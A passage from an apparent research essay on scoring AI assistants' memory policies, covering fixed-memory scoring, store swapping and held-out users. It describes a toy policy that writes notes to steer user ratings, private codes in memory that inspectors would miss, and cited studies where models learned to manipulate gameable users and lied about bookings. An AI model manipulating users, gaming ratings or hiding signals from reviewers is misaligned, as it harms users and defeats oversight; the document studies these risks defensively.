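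In a toy problem from the paper, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it assigns that route no value and takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, it takes the short route.

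Likewise, a memory policy chosen by fixed-memory scoring still reads the real store in deployment and responds to what is there. The search did not reward it for arranging the store beforehand.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in the news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate state and their loyalty as ordinary state, because they thought a recommender may win loyalty with good service but should not try to change what people want.

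They applied the path-specific objective to the score that population-based training used to choose which recommenders to copy. The experiment is therefore fairly close to a memory-policy search, where the outer loop also selects the policies. The fixed-state version computed the score as if users still had their original interests. The policy baseline simulated the interests they would have had under a recommender that picked articles at random. The state baseline used interests in which each user's favourite topic became slightly more appealing at every step.

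Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Each run had 20 environments and lasted 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps. All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary selection. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy and the rate of change in loyalty stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer.

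The drift continued. Even a recommender that chose at random changed users somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing them the same topics. Removing the incentive eliminated only the drift that selection had added.

### Side-effects and unidentifiable effects

This is why Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition. Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour not aimed at influencing it is unlikely to do harm. They compare stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. One example is enough to show that something is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

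Some evidence already suggests that memory stores are not very stable. In Cahyono's experiments, one model overgeneralised from a passing remark even though nobody had selected the notes for their effect on later scores. Fixed-memory scoring would not address a note like that.

Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments cannot identify them over more than one time-step without further assumptions. Suppose a user books a trip in session 1. The booking affects session 2 directly, because the user now needs a hotel near the station. It also acts through the delicate state, which here is the user's trust in the assistant, because a smooth booking increases that trust. A path-specific score would have to keep the first effect and remove the second. That requires a user who has made the booking but has the trust they would have had under the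 default policy, and no experiment on real people can produce such a user.

A simulation can, because the developer controls each part of the user's state separately. Fixed-memory scoring mostly avoids the problem by stopping after one session, but it therefore provides no information about later sessions.

### The running example

Suppose None, Facts and Steer use the same retrieval code and differ only in what they write to memory and in Steer's closing remarks. The developer loads a store of accurate facts about each user. None and Facts both score 0.70, since both can read the loaded facts. Steer scores 0.68. Its users have never heard the closing remarks before, so the remarks lower its score by 0.02, as they did in session 1. With an empty store, None and Facts would each score 0.60 and Steer would score 0.58.

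The table compares this method with the original two-session score and with a method like ALMA's static mode, in which each candidate writes its own memory store from old logs and then serves a new user.

| Policy | Mean of two sessions | Store written by the candidate, new user | Fixed store of accurate facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Facts | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Steer | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

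Steer ranks last only with the fixed store. Static mode removes the 0.04 that Steer gained by changing the user, but Steer keeps the 0.06 from its notes and still ranks first.

Even this result is partly luck. Steer loses because its closing remarks annoy people. A version that wrote the same notes without the remarks would tie with Facts, because fixed-memory scoring neither rewards nor penalises steering notes.

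Protecting only the user, and not the memory store, can still reward steering. A developer might prefer this approach because treating the whole store as delicate seems excessive, and the recommender experiment made a similar distinction when it protected interests but not loyalty. In the example, the developer could carry each candidate's store into session 2 but restore the user. Facts would then average 0.65 again and Steer 0.66. Useful notes would earn credit, but so would steering notes, and Steer would win by 0.01.

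### Prepared stores and real ones

A policy that reads prepared stores well may do worse in deployment, where its own writer will have filled the stores over many months and left its tendencies and mistakes in them.

Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem in *AMemGym*. Their simulated users' circumstances change over ten periods, and assistants answer multiple-choice questions that depend on the latest circumstances. The researchers tested ten memory configurations twice, once taking notes on their own conversations with the users and once taking notes on conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect memory, the configuration that did best with its own conversations scored 0.291, but it scored 0.253 and came fourth with GPT-4.1's.

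A developer who relied on the borrowed conversations would have picked a configuration that scored 0.275 on its own conversations, so the mistake would have been fairly minor. But these systems still wrote their own memory entries, and giving them entries from another writer could distort the ranking more.

The amount of history in the store also matters. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared five memory systems on the chats and emails of six fictional users. With three weeks of history, a system that keeps a short, curated summary of what matters did best, answering 94.2% of questions correctly. By nine weeks it had discarded much of the early material, and its accuracy on questions about that material had dropped from 96.3% to 72.2%. A system that stores facts in a graph, along with who stated them, had overtaken it. Prepared stores that cover only a few weeks could therefore favour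 a way of reading that does worse over longer histories.

A more basic obstacle with searches like ALMA is that they can change the storage structure itself. One candidate may keep a graph of which objects are in which room while another keeps a library of strategies, so no single prepared store would load into both. The developer could require a common format, such as a plain list of sentences, but this would rule out many of the designs the search is meant to find. Alternatively, each candidate could convert the same raw logs into its own format, but it would then be writing its own store again, as in static mode, and would earn credit for its notes.

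### Stores written by a candidate's ancestor

Real logs can provide realistic memory stores, but in a company that already has an assistant with memory, those stores come from the policy now in use. An earlier search probably selected that policy, and many of the new candidates will be variants of it.

Suppose each candidate starts from a store its parent wrote. A child of Steer inherits the habits of writing and following notes about ratings, along with a store full of such notes. It scores 0.74, while a child of Facts scores 0.70. Steer's child benefits from the notes Steer wrote, even though no candidate benefits from its own writing. The same correlation between a policy and its circumstances produced cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, but here it spans two generations.

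Giving every candidate the same store helps unless that store came from Steer. Any candidate that follows the rating notes will gain from them, and Steer's descendants are the most likely to do so. If a descendant wins, it goes into the product and writes the stores for the next search.

The problem arises because the setup violates a condition in the theory. Farquhar and colleagues require that the agent's action not affect the default value of the delicate state, even indirectly. An inherited store meets this condition within one round but not across rounds, because the policy chosen today affects the stores that its successors will start from.

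ALMA and MemEvolve avoid this problem because no candidate inherits a store. In fixed-memory scoring, the developer can avoid it by having a policy from outside the search write the stores. Live users are a harder problem, because someone who has used the product for a year has expectations that the current policy helped form and will bring them to the test whatever the store contains.

### No pressure towards useful notes

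The design's last weakness is that None and Facts tie, so the search can't favor a policy that remembers things over one that doesn't. If it chooses None, users lose the 0.10 that accurate notes would have added to every later session. A language model that proposes candidates will probably write sensible notes anyway, drawing on its general knowledge of what memory is for. But if it introduces a bug in the code that saves entries, the score won't change.

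How much scoring from a fixed memory misses depends on how much the writing method affects accuracy, and the evidence is mixed. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested all nine combinations of three writing methods and three retrieval methods on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with language-model re-ranking. They report that the choice of writing method made a difference of only 3 to 8 points, but this understates their results, since the gap was 13 points with keyword search. Still, the best combination stored raw pieces of conversation and didn't use a language model for writing.

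They tested one model on one benchmark. Spencer argues that short histories hide the value of writing memories well. In his audit, systems failed 24% of questions that relied on badly written facts and 2% of those that relied on cleanly written ones. The systems also differed in other ways, so he claims only an association.

Feedback from later answers can also improve an assistant's note-taking. Cheng and colleagues let a language model revise the prompt that controlled how an assistant took notes. When the model saw the questions, the assistant's answers and the correct answers, note-taking failures fell from 29.3% to 26.3%, and the memory score rose from 0.172 to 0.197. Showing it only the questions raised the memory score by the same amount but barely changed the rate of note-taking failures. Fixed-memory scoring gives up this feedback, but the overall benefit of seeing the answers was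 small in that experiment.

One workaround is to have the assistant save raw transcripts and to limit the search to better ways of reading them. On LoCoMo, this would lower scores little or not at all. In Spencer's nine-week test, a model that read the entire history did about as well as the best memory system, and which one scored higher depended on which model did the grading. But reading the entire history cost roughly twice as much per question.

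## Swapping in memory written by other policies

Fixed-memory scoring needs memory stores from outside the search, which take work to prepare and may differ from those a real assistant builds up. *Memory swapping* uses stores written by the other candidates instead. Each candidate writes notes as usual, but the developer scores it on sessions that start from another candidate's store. If it writes notes that steer future sessions, another candidate's score benefits from them.

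### Context swapping

The idea comes from *context swapping*, which Krueger and colleagues proposed to remedy the behaviour their two tests had exposed. *N* learners train in parallel in *N* copies of the same environment. At each step, every learner observes, acts, receives its reward and moves to the next copy. If a learner gives up reward now to improve the next state, it leaves before the improvement arrives, and the next learner in that copy gets the benefit.

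For this to work, *N* must be larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection. Otherwise a learner could return to a copy and benefit from its earlier influence there before the outer loop ranks it. The copies also must not influence each other.

In both the prediction test and the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. It also worked on the Q-learning agents, none of which ended up cooperating most of the time. Each agent's state depended on another agent's last move, so its own cooperation was no longer correlated with a good state.

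Krueger and colleagues attribute the effect on population-based training to relative performance. The outer loop ranks learners against each other. A cooperator gives up some of its own reward and raises the reward of the learner that comes after it, which improves that competitor's rank.

Swapping worked less well in small populations with frequent selection. With 10 learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Kinship may explain this, though this is an inference. Selection copies the best learners, and a cooperator's copies also cooperate. With ten learners, a cooperator will often move into a state that one of its copies has just improved.

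### Why it failed in the news recommender

Krueger and colleagues found that swapping did not help in the toy news service. When population-based training was selecting the recommenders, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed. Without selection, it mainly made the recommenders learn worse.

They believe the method doesn't suit this environment. All 20 copies start with the same users but diverge, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another.

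Farquhar and colleagues later included context swapping in their own recommender experiment. At first, users' interests drifted more slowly because moving between copies slowed the recommenders' learning. But the moves also regularised the recommenders, keeping them from fitting one audience too closely. Accuracy improved, and the interests eventually drifted more. Farquhar and colleagues also attribute the method's poor results over many time-steps to the divergence between copies. They add that each learner returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps, so swapping only weakens the incentive to influence users.

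Coming back matters more in the recommender than in the two tests, perhaps because a learner's influence lasts longer there, though this is again an inference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state records only the last move, and the next learner overwrites it. Changes in users' interests last, so a recommender that returns after 20 steps finds users whose interests still reflect some of its own influence, along with that of 19 others.

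Path-specific scores did reduce the drift in this environment, so there was something for swapping to remove.

### Rotating readers through stores

A memory-policy search can avoid the divergence by reusing the same user histories in every round. Suppose None, Facts and Steer each read a log of one user's Tokyo conversation and write a store from it. The developer gives Steer's store to Facts, None's store to Steer and Facts's store to None, and each policy handles the Kyoto request with the store it received. The developer then rotates the stores so that each policy handles the request again with its other rival's store. With *n* candidates, each policy reads every rival's store over *n* − 1 rounds and never reads its own. Its score is the average over those rounds.

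The histories must match because each store is about a particular person. If Facts received notes on somebody else's trips, its score would mostly measure how well it ignores irrelevant entries.

A log is enough when the user can't react. Otherwise, each candidate policy must run the first session with its own copy of the same simulated user. That copy stays paired with the resulting memory store when stores are swapped, so any policy that reads Steer's notes also interacts with the user Steer has influenced.

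Swapping has an advantage over fixed-memory scoring when the users are real people, because a developer can hand both a person and their memory store to a different policy for the next session. But each person has only one second session, so the developer needs enough people to cover every pairing of a policy that writes the memory with a policy that reads it.

Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute. ALMA's 43 designs would need 1,806 pairings for each user history. The developer could instead sample a few rivals for each candidate, but some candidates would then get better stores than others.

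Searches that add one candidate at a time create a similar problem. A late candidate in MAPE could read stores from any program in the archive, while an early one could read only those from the seed programs. If the stores improve during the search, later candidates score higher even if they are no better at reading memory. Giving every candidate the same selection of stores would fix this, but that would be fixed-memory scoring with stores taken from the search.

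### What the swapped score rewards

Let *a_i* be what candidate *i* earns by its own conduct and *b_i* what its writing is worth to whoever reads it. If users remember earlier sessions, *b_i* includes the changes it leaves in them. The ordinary multi-session score is *a_i* + *b_i*. Write *B* for the sum of all the *b* values. A candidate that reads every store except its own receives, on average, (*B* − *b_i*)/(*n* − 1) from its rivals' writing, so its swapped score is

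S_i = a_i + (B − b_i) / (n − 1).

*B* is the same for everyone. Candidate *i* therefore beats candidate *k* by

(a_i − a_k) − (b_i − b_k) / (n − 1).

Writing better memory now lowers a candidate's rank, whether the memory's value comes from useful facts or from steering. The candidate that writes the best store is the only one that never reads it. The same effect appeared in Krueger and colleagues' tests, where the cooperator improved a competitor's rank.

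The penalty shrinks as the population grows. If one candidate's writing is worth 0.10 more than another's, the better writer loses 0.05 with three candidates and about 0.005 with twenty. In a very large population, all candidates read almost the same mix of stores, so a candidate's writing has almost no effect on its own score.

The developer can also cancel the penalty in a small population by letting each candidate read its own store once for every *n* − 1 times it reads a rival's. Every candidate then gains *B*/*n* from the stores. But this also restores any benefit that depends on reading one's own notes, at 1/*n* of its full size.

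Each policy in the running example has two sessions, and written memory affects only the second. Averaged over both sessions, *a* is 0.60 for None and Facts and 0.59 for Steer, whose closing remarks lower it by 0.02 in session 1. The value of *b* is 0 for None, 0.05 for Facts and 0.10 for Steer. The large populations in the table contain equal numbers of the three policies.

| Policy | Own store and user | Store and user swapped, 3 candidates | Store and user swapped, large population | Only store swapped, large population |
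|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0.643 |
| Facts | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.643 |
| Steer | 0.69 | 0.615 | 0.64 | 0.653 |

With three candidates, swapping both the store and the user puts Steer last but None ahead of Facts. The None policy ranks first because it reads what the other two wrote and leaves them nothing useful to read. In a large population, None and Facts tie, as they did under fixed-memory scoring.

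In these figures, Steer's closing remarks lower its score only in session 1. A user whose first session used None or Facts would first hear them in session 2 and might be annoyed then too. Counting that annoyance would lower Steer's score with three candidates to 0.605, and Steer would still come last.

### Leaving the user in place

Swapping only the stores is much simpler, because a store is a file while a user may be a person. As the last column of the table shows, Steer still loses the gain from its rating notes, but in session 2 it is again paired with the user it influenced, which adds 0.04 to that session's score. After subtracting the 0.02 it lost in session 1 and averaging over the two sessions, Steer finishes 0.01 ahead of Facts.

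A small population hides this. Steer's store is worth 0.03 more than Facts's on average over the two sessions, so its lead with *n* candidates is

0.01 − 0.03 / (n − 1).

With three candidate policies, Facts leads Steer by 0.005. With four they tie, and with more than four Steer leads. A developer who tried the method on three policies and then added more would see the ranking reverse, even though neither policy had changed.

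### Reading a rival's notes

The formula assumes that a memory store has the same value for every policy that reads it. That can't hold when policies use different formats, because a policy that expects a list of sentences may not be able to read a graph written by another.

Ding and colleagues offer a partial solution. In MAPE's programs, a separate module composes the retrieved text into context for the answering model. They used an adapter to put this module from one evolved program into five hand-designed memory systems. On LongMemEval, accuracy rose in all five, by 2.75 to 9.25 points. A developer could therefore swap in another policy's memory at the point where a program passes retrieved text to this module, however the program stored it.

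The program that wrote the memory would then also handle retrieval, so the score would no longer push the search toward better retrieval, as fixed-memory scoring does. A good composing module also can't supply information that the other program failed to find. The gain was smallest in Mem0, where Ding and colleagues attribute most failures to missing information.

Even when a model can read another policy's memory store, the notes may not suit that model. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with notes from different language models. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 52.2% of problems on a mathematics benchmark without memory, 60.0% with notes drawn from its own attempts, and 50.6% with notes from a 32-billion-parameter model. On an easier mathematics benchmark, the larger model's notes worked about as well as the smaller model's own.

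Other results are more favourable. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, and best with their own. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), the smallest model did better with other models' memories than with its own.

These experiments changed the language model, whereas candidates in a memory-policy search often share one, which may make their notes easier to exchange. Still, some of the benefit of memory seems to come from a fit between writer and reader. The deployed policy will mostly read its own notes, so this fit matters, but a swapped score leaves it out even when it is harmless.

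### Private conventions

A writer and reader can also fit each other by sharing a code. Suppose Steer's writer saves "closing style 2", and its reader's instructions explain that style 2 means asking for the rating before discussing prices. Somebody inspecting the store would see nothing wrong. Facts lacks those instructions and could not use the entry, so the code would add nothing to the score in a swap.

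Research on multi-agent games shows how much a team's performance can depend on conventions that only its members share. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, so they rely on a limited supply of hints. Agents trained with a leading method scored 23.97 with their training partners, but only 2.52 in *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In one case, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this as an instruction to play the second card.

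A search can likewise reward a memory writer and its reader together for any signal that works. The analogy is limited because those agents invented their conventions over very long training, while a memory search tries a few dozen programs whose notes are mostly in ordinary language.

Language models can nevertheless adopt arbitrary conventions without any training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the other can see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Players with no agreed code should remove the wall, for a safe total of 5.

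Gemini 3 Pro regularly used "light on" to mean the cat and coordinated well with itself, but GPT-5.2 treated "light on" as naturally meaning the dog. In one game, Gemini signalled even though it noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often.

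Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs for both players, which is closer to what a memory search does. The two halves of each program played well together but did much worse when paired with halves of other programs, even when the same model had written both programs.

### Making codes harder to use

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, trains an agent with a partner for whom the game's interchangeable labels have been shuffled. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working. Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the score with familiar partners almost unchanged. When the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, other-play raised it from 17.65 to 22.07.

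A developer could try something similar with memory by randomly renaming tags and field names between writing and reading. "Closing style 2" might become "closing style 7", which would break the code. A plain note such as "prefer trains; fewer transfers" would keep its meaning. But codes that don't depend on labels would also survive. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling the colours could not prevent. A memory writer might similarly use the length or order of its notes as a code.

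In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 in cross-play, and that its own method narrowed the gap much further. An agent trained by that method interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it ignores any hidden meaning in them.

Hayler and colleagues instead gave every agent a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. For agents that chose their moves directly, the instruction reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped programs much less. Some agents also became too cautious and took the safe option in games where they should have worked out a convention during play. A similar instruction to memory writers might produce notes that any reader could understand, but these notes would probably be longer.

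### Candidates from one family

Swapping removes the benefit of a private convention only if the rival policy doesn't share it. In the searches described so far, most candidates have common ancestors. In the accuracy-only MAPE run that Ding and colleagues illustrate, revisions mostly extended one chain. The search that also counted cost branched more.

Suppose ten of twenty candidates descend from Steer and understand the code for asking early, which is worth 0.06 to them in the second session. Each descendant reads a relative's store in 9 of its 19 swaps, so it gains about 0.028 on average. The other ten candidates gain nothing. If the descendants win and multiply, each will read relatives' stores in more of its swaps in the next round. Enlarging the population doesn't help, because the gain depends on the share of relatives in it.

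Hu and colleagues saw conventions spread through a group in this way. They trained two populations of four agents each, and changing partners within a population gave its agents a common code. Agents scored about 23.45 with members of their own population and about 20 with members of the other. The two populations used colour hints in very different ways, but the gap was modest because the agents seldom used them.

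As a precaution, a developer could swap stores only between unrelated candidates, using the record of each program's parents in MAPE's archive to exclude close relatives. But after a few rounds of selection, there may be no unrelated candidates left. Running several separate searches and swapping stores between them would be closer to cross-play. Using a different proposing model in each search would help, since each model has its own tendencies.

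Some conventions would work even then. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, programs from different models independently used the same code, which matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. Models that have never exchanged a program might likewise write the same thing about a user who gives generous ratings.

### Crediting the writer for other readers' results

Swapping as described so far gives no reason to write useful notes. A developer can restore one by also looking at the results from the writer's side and crediting each candidate with the average score its rivals achieve from its store. If *A* is the sum of all the *a* values, this writer's score is

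W_i = b_i + (A − a_i) / (n − 1).

Facts now beats None, because every rival does better with accurate notes than with an empty store.

*Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that partly resembles this. A writing model turns each step of a task into a memory entry, and a reading model adapts the stored entries for whichever language model acts next. During training, the acting model can change from step to step. The system learns from the most successful runs, which rewards entries that remain useful after a change of model. It also trains more with the models it has helped least. The paper reports that the system outperformed the other memory methods tested on three question-answering benchmarks and still worked with unfamiliar models.

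However, the writing and reading models train together, so they could in principle develop a private code that the reading model translates for the model that acts. To keep such a code from raising the writer's score, the entire reader has to be trained separately from the writer, including any part that rewrites notes before the assistant sees them.

Memory can still steer a session when an unrelated policy reads it. The note "Open with that, and ask for the rating before discussing prices" is in plain English, so any assistant can follow it. If the developer restores the user before each session, Facts's store adds 0.10 to a rival's session and Steer's adds 0.16. Steer would lose the extra 0.06 only if it had written the rating notes in a code that the rival couldn't read.

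A developer might add the two scores together to reward good reading and good writing at once. But the sum is

S_i + W_i = (a_i + b_i)(n − 2) / (n − 1) + (A + B) / (n − 1).

The last term is the same for every candidate, so with three or more candidates, the sum ranks them in the same order as the ordinary multi-session score, and Steer comes first again. The developer would have run many more sessions and removed only the benefits that depend on a particular writer and reader.

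Yang and colleagues' formal objective, to maximise performance under the least favourable assignment of models, suggests a stricter version. In practice they only approximate this objective by choosing poorly served models more often. A developer could similarly credit a writer with the smallest gain that any reader gets from its notes. If one reader in the pool reliably refused to follow instructions about ratings, Steer's rating notes would add nothing to that minimum. But a reader that was bad at using memory would also lower the credit for useful notes. If the user moved along with the store, even the reader that refused would receive a user who had learned not to compare hotels.

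## Testing on held-out users

Besides swapping stores, a developer can test a policy on *held-out users*, real or simulated, whose sessions played no part in the search. The term covers two designs. In a *user-level split*, the developer runs the search on some users and checks the winning policy on others. The policy starts with an empty store for each new user and takes its own notes. In *cross-user reading*, a candidate writes notes from some users' sessions and then reads them in scored sessions with different people, so its score can't benefit from changes it caused in the people it wrote about.

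### How published searches divide their data

Ding and colleagues kept whole conversations together when they split the data for the MAPE search. They gave the search the first two LoCoMo conversations, with 233 questions, and kept the other eight, with 1,307 questions, for evaluation. They split LongMemEval by question, keeping each question with its own chat history, and used 100 questions for the search and 400 for evaluation. The proposer never sees the evaluation portion, but the researchers use it to choose the final program.

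ALMA's benchmarks have no users, so Xiong and colleagues split tasks into a learning set and a testing set. They picked the design that did best on the learning set and ran it through the same two phases on the testing set, without its notes from the learning set. For MultiSessionCollab, Mehri and colleagues trained their note-writing models on 100 user profiles and evaluated them on 100 others, with different problems.

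Searches do favor programs that suit their own data. Ding and colleagues took the programs selected on LoCoMo and ran them unchanged on LongMemEval, where they answered 65.5% and 64.25% of the questions correctly. The programs selected on LongMemEval itself reached 77% and 72.25%. On LoCoMo, the programs selected on LongMemEval scored about 3 to 7 points lower than those selected on LoCoMo. Some of these differences may come from the answering model, since the two searches used different ones. The programs still beat all five hand-designed memory systems on the benchmark they weren't selected on, so most of what the searches found was general.

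### What a split detects

Suppose the travel assistant's search happened to run on people who had enjoyed their last trip, and Steer's notes included an instruction for the later assistant to mention that trip. The reminder has no effect on new users, many of whom had a miserable time. If Steer loses all its steering gains, it averages 0.64 over two sessions, just below Facts's 0.65. If the tactic works on travellers in general, Steer stays at 0.69 and wins again.

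Testing on held-out users detects overfitting to particular users. The star ratings come from different users but still measure the same thing, so a tactic that raises ratings from everyone will pass the test.

Even the overfitted version would be hard to detect by comparing it with Facts. If sessions are independent passes and failures, it would take about 18,000 sessions per policy for a gap of 0.01 to be twice its standard error. Steer's fall from 0.69 to 0.64 is easier to detect, requiring about 700 sessions on each side of the split. But the winner of any search tends to score lower on new data because its winning score was partly luck, so the developer would have to check whether Steer fell further than the other finalists.

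A further difficulty is specific to memory policies, which are procedures for learning about whichever users they meet. The instruction "record whatever led to high ratings" contains nothing about any user in the search. With one new user, the policy might note in session 1 that she warms to praise for her planning, and use this in session 2. With another, it might find that he rates generously when he is in a hurry. Because this procedure generalises to new users, it would pass a test on held-out users.

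### Learning to target a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user feedback could teach a model to manipulate only the people it works on. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, a second model played the users and rated the conversations. Training then reinforced the best-rated sixteenth and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

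In one setting, users brought a chatbot therapist problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. Some users were *gameable*, meaning that harmful responses, such as encouragement to keep gambling, could win their approval. The others rated sound advice higher. A block of the prompt labelled as the AI's memory gave each user's background, and it described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately.

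The model could learn to target gameable users without a description of them as gullible. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of user, Williams and colleagues replaced the description with hints of a favourite colour, such as a lucky red armband for gameable users and a blue stress ball for the others. The model learned to target gameable users faster than before, possibly because a warning that someone is gullible makes a model more careful. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

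The colour result is more worrying for memory. A reviewer who found "has a lucky red armband" in a memory store would see a harmless personal detail, but it could determine how the assistant treats that user in later sessions.

The harmful behaviour appeared even though the model was always dealing with new users, since it never saw the same opening situation twice in training. The behaviour also carried over to topics that Williams and colleagues had held out, and sometimes to quite different settings. A model rewarded in training for nudging people towards risky choices also lied to users about whether their bookings had gone through.

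A test on a small group of held-out users could easily miss targeting of this kind. If 2% of people are susceptible, a random group of 19 has a 68% chance of containing none of them, and a group of 100 has a 13% chance. Even in larger groups, averaging the scores would hide the targeting. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as it had before training.

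These experiments changed a model's weights, used only simulated users, and in the therapy setting scored a single reply per conversation. A memory-policy search would have more trouble discovering the same tactic from scores. If manipulation raised the five-star rate by 0.30 among 2% of users, the average would rise by only 0.006, which is too little for a search with a few dozen candidates to detect. But a proposer that reads transcripts might spot the tactic, and a policy that records whatever pleased each user doesn't need to identify the 2%, because it adapts to each person's weak points separately.

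Susceptible users may also not be a fixed group that a developer could set aside for testing. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that susceptibility varied with how a message was framed, that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and that some effects lasted at least a week. The same person might resist Steer while planning a holiday but give in when a flight has just been cancelled.

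### Matched pairs of users

A better test for targeting would compare users who differ in one respect. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* for customer-service assistants whose operators give them a hidden sales goal. They asked each of 15 models to choose between two options in an everyday decision, such as a $150 travel voucher and a $420 refund. They kept the cases where the model had a clear preference, then told it to get the customer to take the other option.

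Each customer message came in a vulnerable version and a control version. For example, the customer said in the vulnerable version that money was extremely tight, and in the control version that it was not an issue. The researchers measured how much the goal increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation to pressure the customer, and subtracted the increase for the control version from the increase for the vulnerable one. Subtracting removes from the measurement any pressure that the assistant applies to everybody.

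Across nine open-source models with an openly stated goal, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for customers who said they were anxious, 10.4 for those short of money, and −3.4 for those who said they didn't understand the subject. There was no effect for those with nobody to talk to. Of all 15 models, 12 used distress or financial strain to push the goal, while GPT-6.1-sol hardly pushed it. The study shows that models readily target vulnerable people when given a reason to, but it doesn't show that a search would give them one, because these models were following a prompt and had not learned from feedback.

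A developer could run each finalist in a memory-policy search on simulated users paired in the same way. It would be a warning sign if Steer's advantage over Facts were much larger with users who mention money worries than with their twins who don't. This comparison would miss a tactic that works equally well on everyone, so the developer would need another test for that.

Holding out kinds of vulnerability as well as people would help. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise exploitative replies. The best identified them with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, but detection was weaker for vulnerabilities absent from training. Testing only on anxious users and users short of money might similarly miss a policy that exploits loneliness.

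### Reading notes about other people

Cross-user reading can only test memories that are useful to other users. "Check whether the museum is closed on Mondays before building a day around it" helps the next traveller as much as the one whose trip prompted it, but "Prefers trains; fewer transfers" does not, because the next traveller may prefer buses. The design therefore suits lessons from an agent's own work, and ALMA's scoring already comes close to this design.

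The consumer assistant is the harder case because much of the value of its memory is personal. The table compares the two designs in the running example, under the generous assumption that irrelevant facts about another person do no harm. In the PersistBench tests, unrelated memories often distorted answers.

| Policy | User-level split, general tactic | User-level split, tactic specific to search users | Cross-user reading, general tactic | Cross-user reading, tactic specific to one person |
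|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Facts | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Steer | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The split columns average two sessions, and the cross-user columns show one session with a user new to the policy. Steer loses the 0.04 it had gained by changing the user, as the design intends. Both policies also lose the 0.10 they had gained from accurate facts. But "ask for the rating before discussing prices" also works on new users, so Steer keeps that 0.06. Its annoying closing remarks lower its score by 0.02, which leaves it 0.04 ahead of Facts. A policy that wrote honest general lessons would beat Steer only if those lessons added more than 0.04 per session.

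So the design removes one reward for steering but strengthens the search's preference for steering that works on anybody. It also pushes candidates to turn observations about one person into general rules. For example, "Gets overwhelmed by long lists; offer two hotels" might become "offer users two hotels", and people who wanted eight would get two.

One response is to divide the memory store, testing general lessons on other people and scoring personal facts some other way. The developer would then need a rule for what counts as general. If the candidate decides what is general, it can put its rating notes in whichever category has the weaker test.

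With simulated users, the developer could instead create a twin who has the same budget and tastes as the original user but has never met the assistant. Personal facts would earn credit again, but so would rating notes. The scores would be the same as those of a new user with the candidate's own store, where Steer scored 0.74 and Facts 0.70.

Real people have no such twins, and moving entries from one user to another can expose private information. An entry like "cut her travel budget after the divorce; avoid honeymoon hotels" would bring one customer's private life into another's session, where the assistant might repeat it. Removing the name may not be enough if the two people know each other. General lessons are safer, but a lesson drawn from one unusual trip can still identify the traveller. The developer could use only lessons supported by many users' sessions, which would exclude rarer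 ones, or ask for consent, which would make the test group less typical.

### When every user comes from one simulator

Simulated users avoid the privacy problem, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes them as a cheaper alternative to live comparisons. But when the paper compared parallel conversations with people and simulated users, it found consistent differences.

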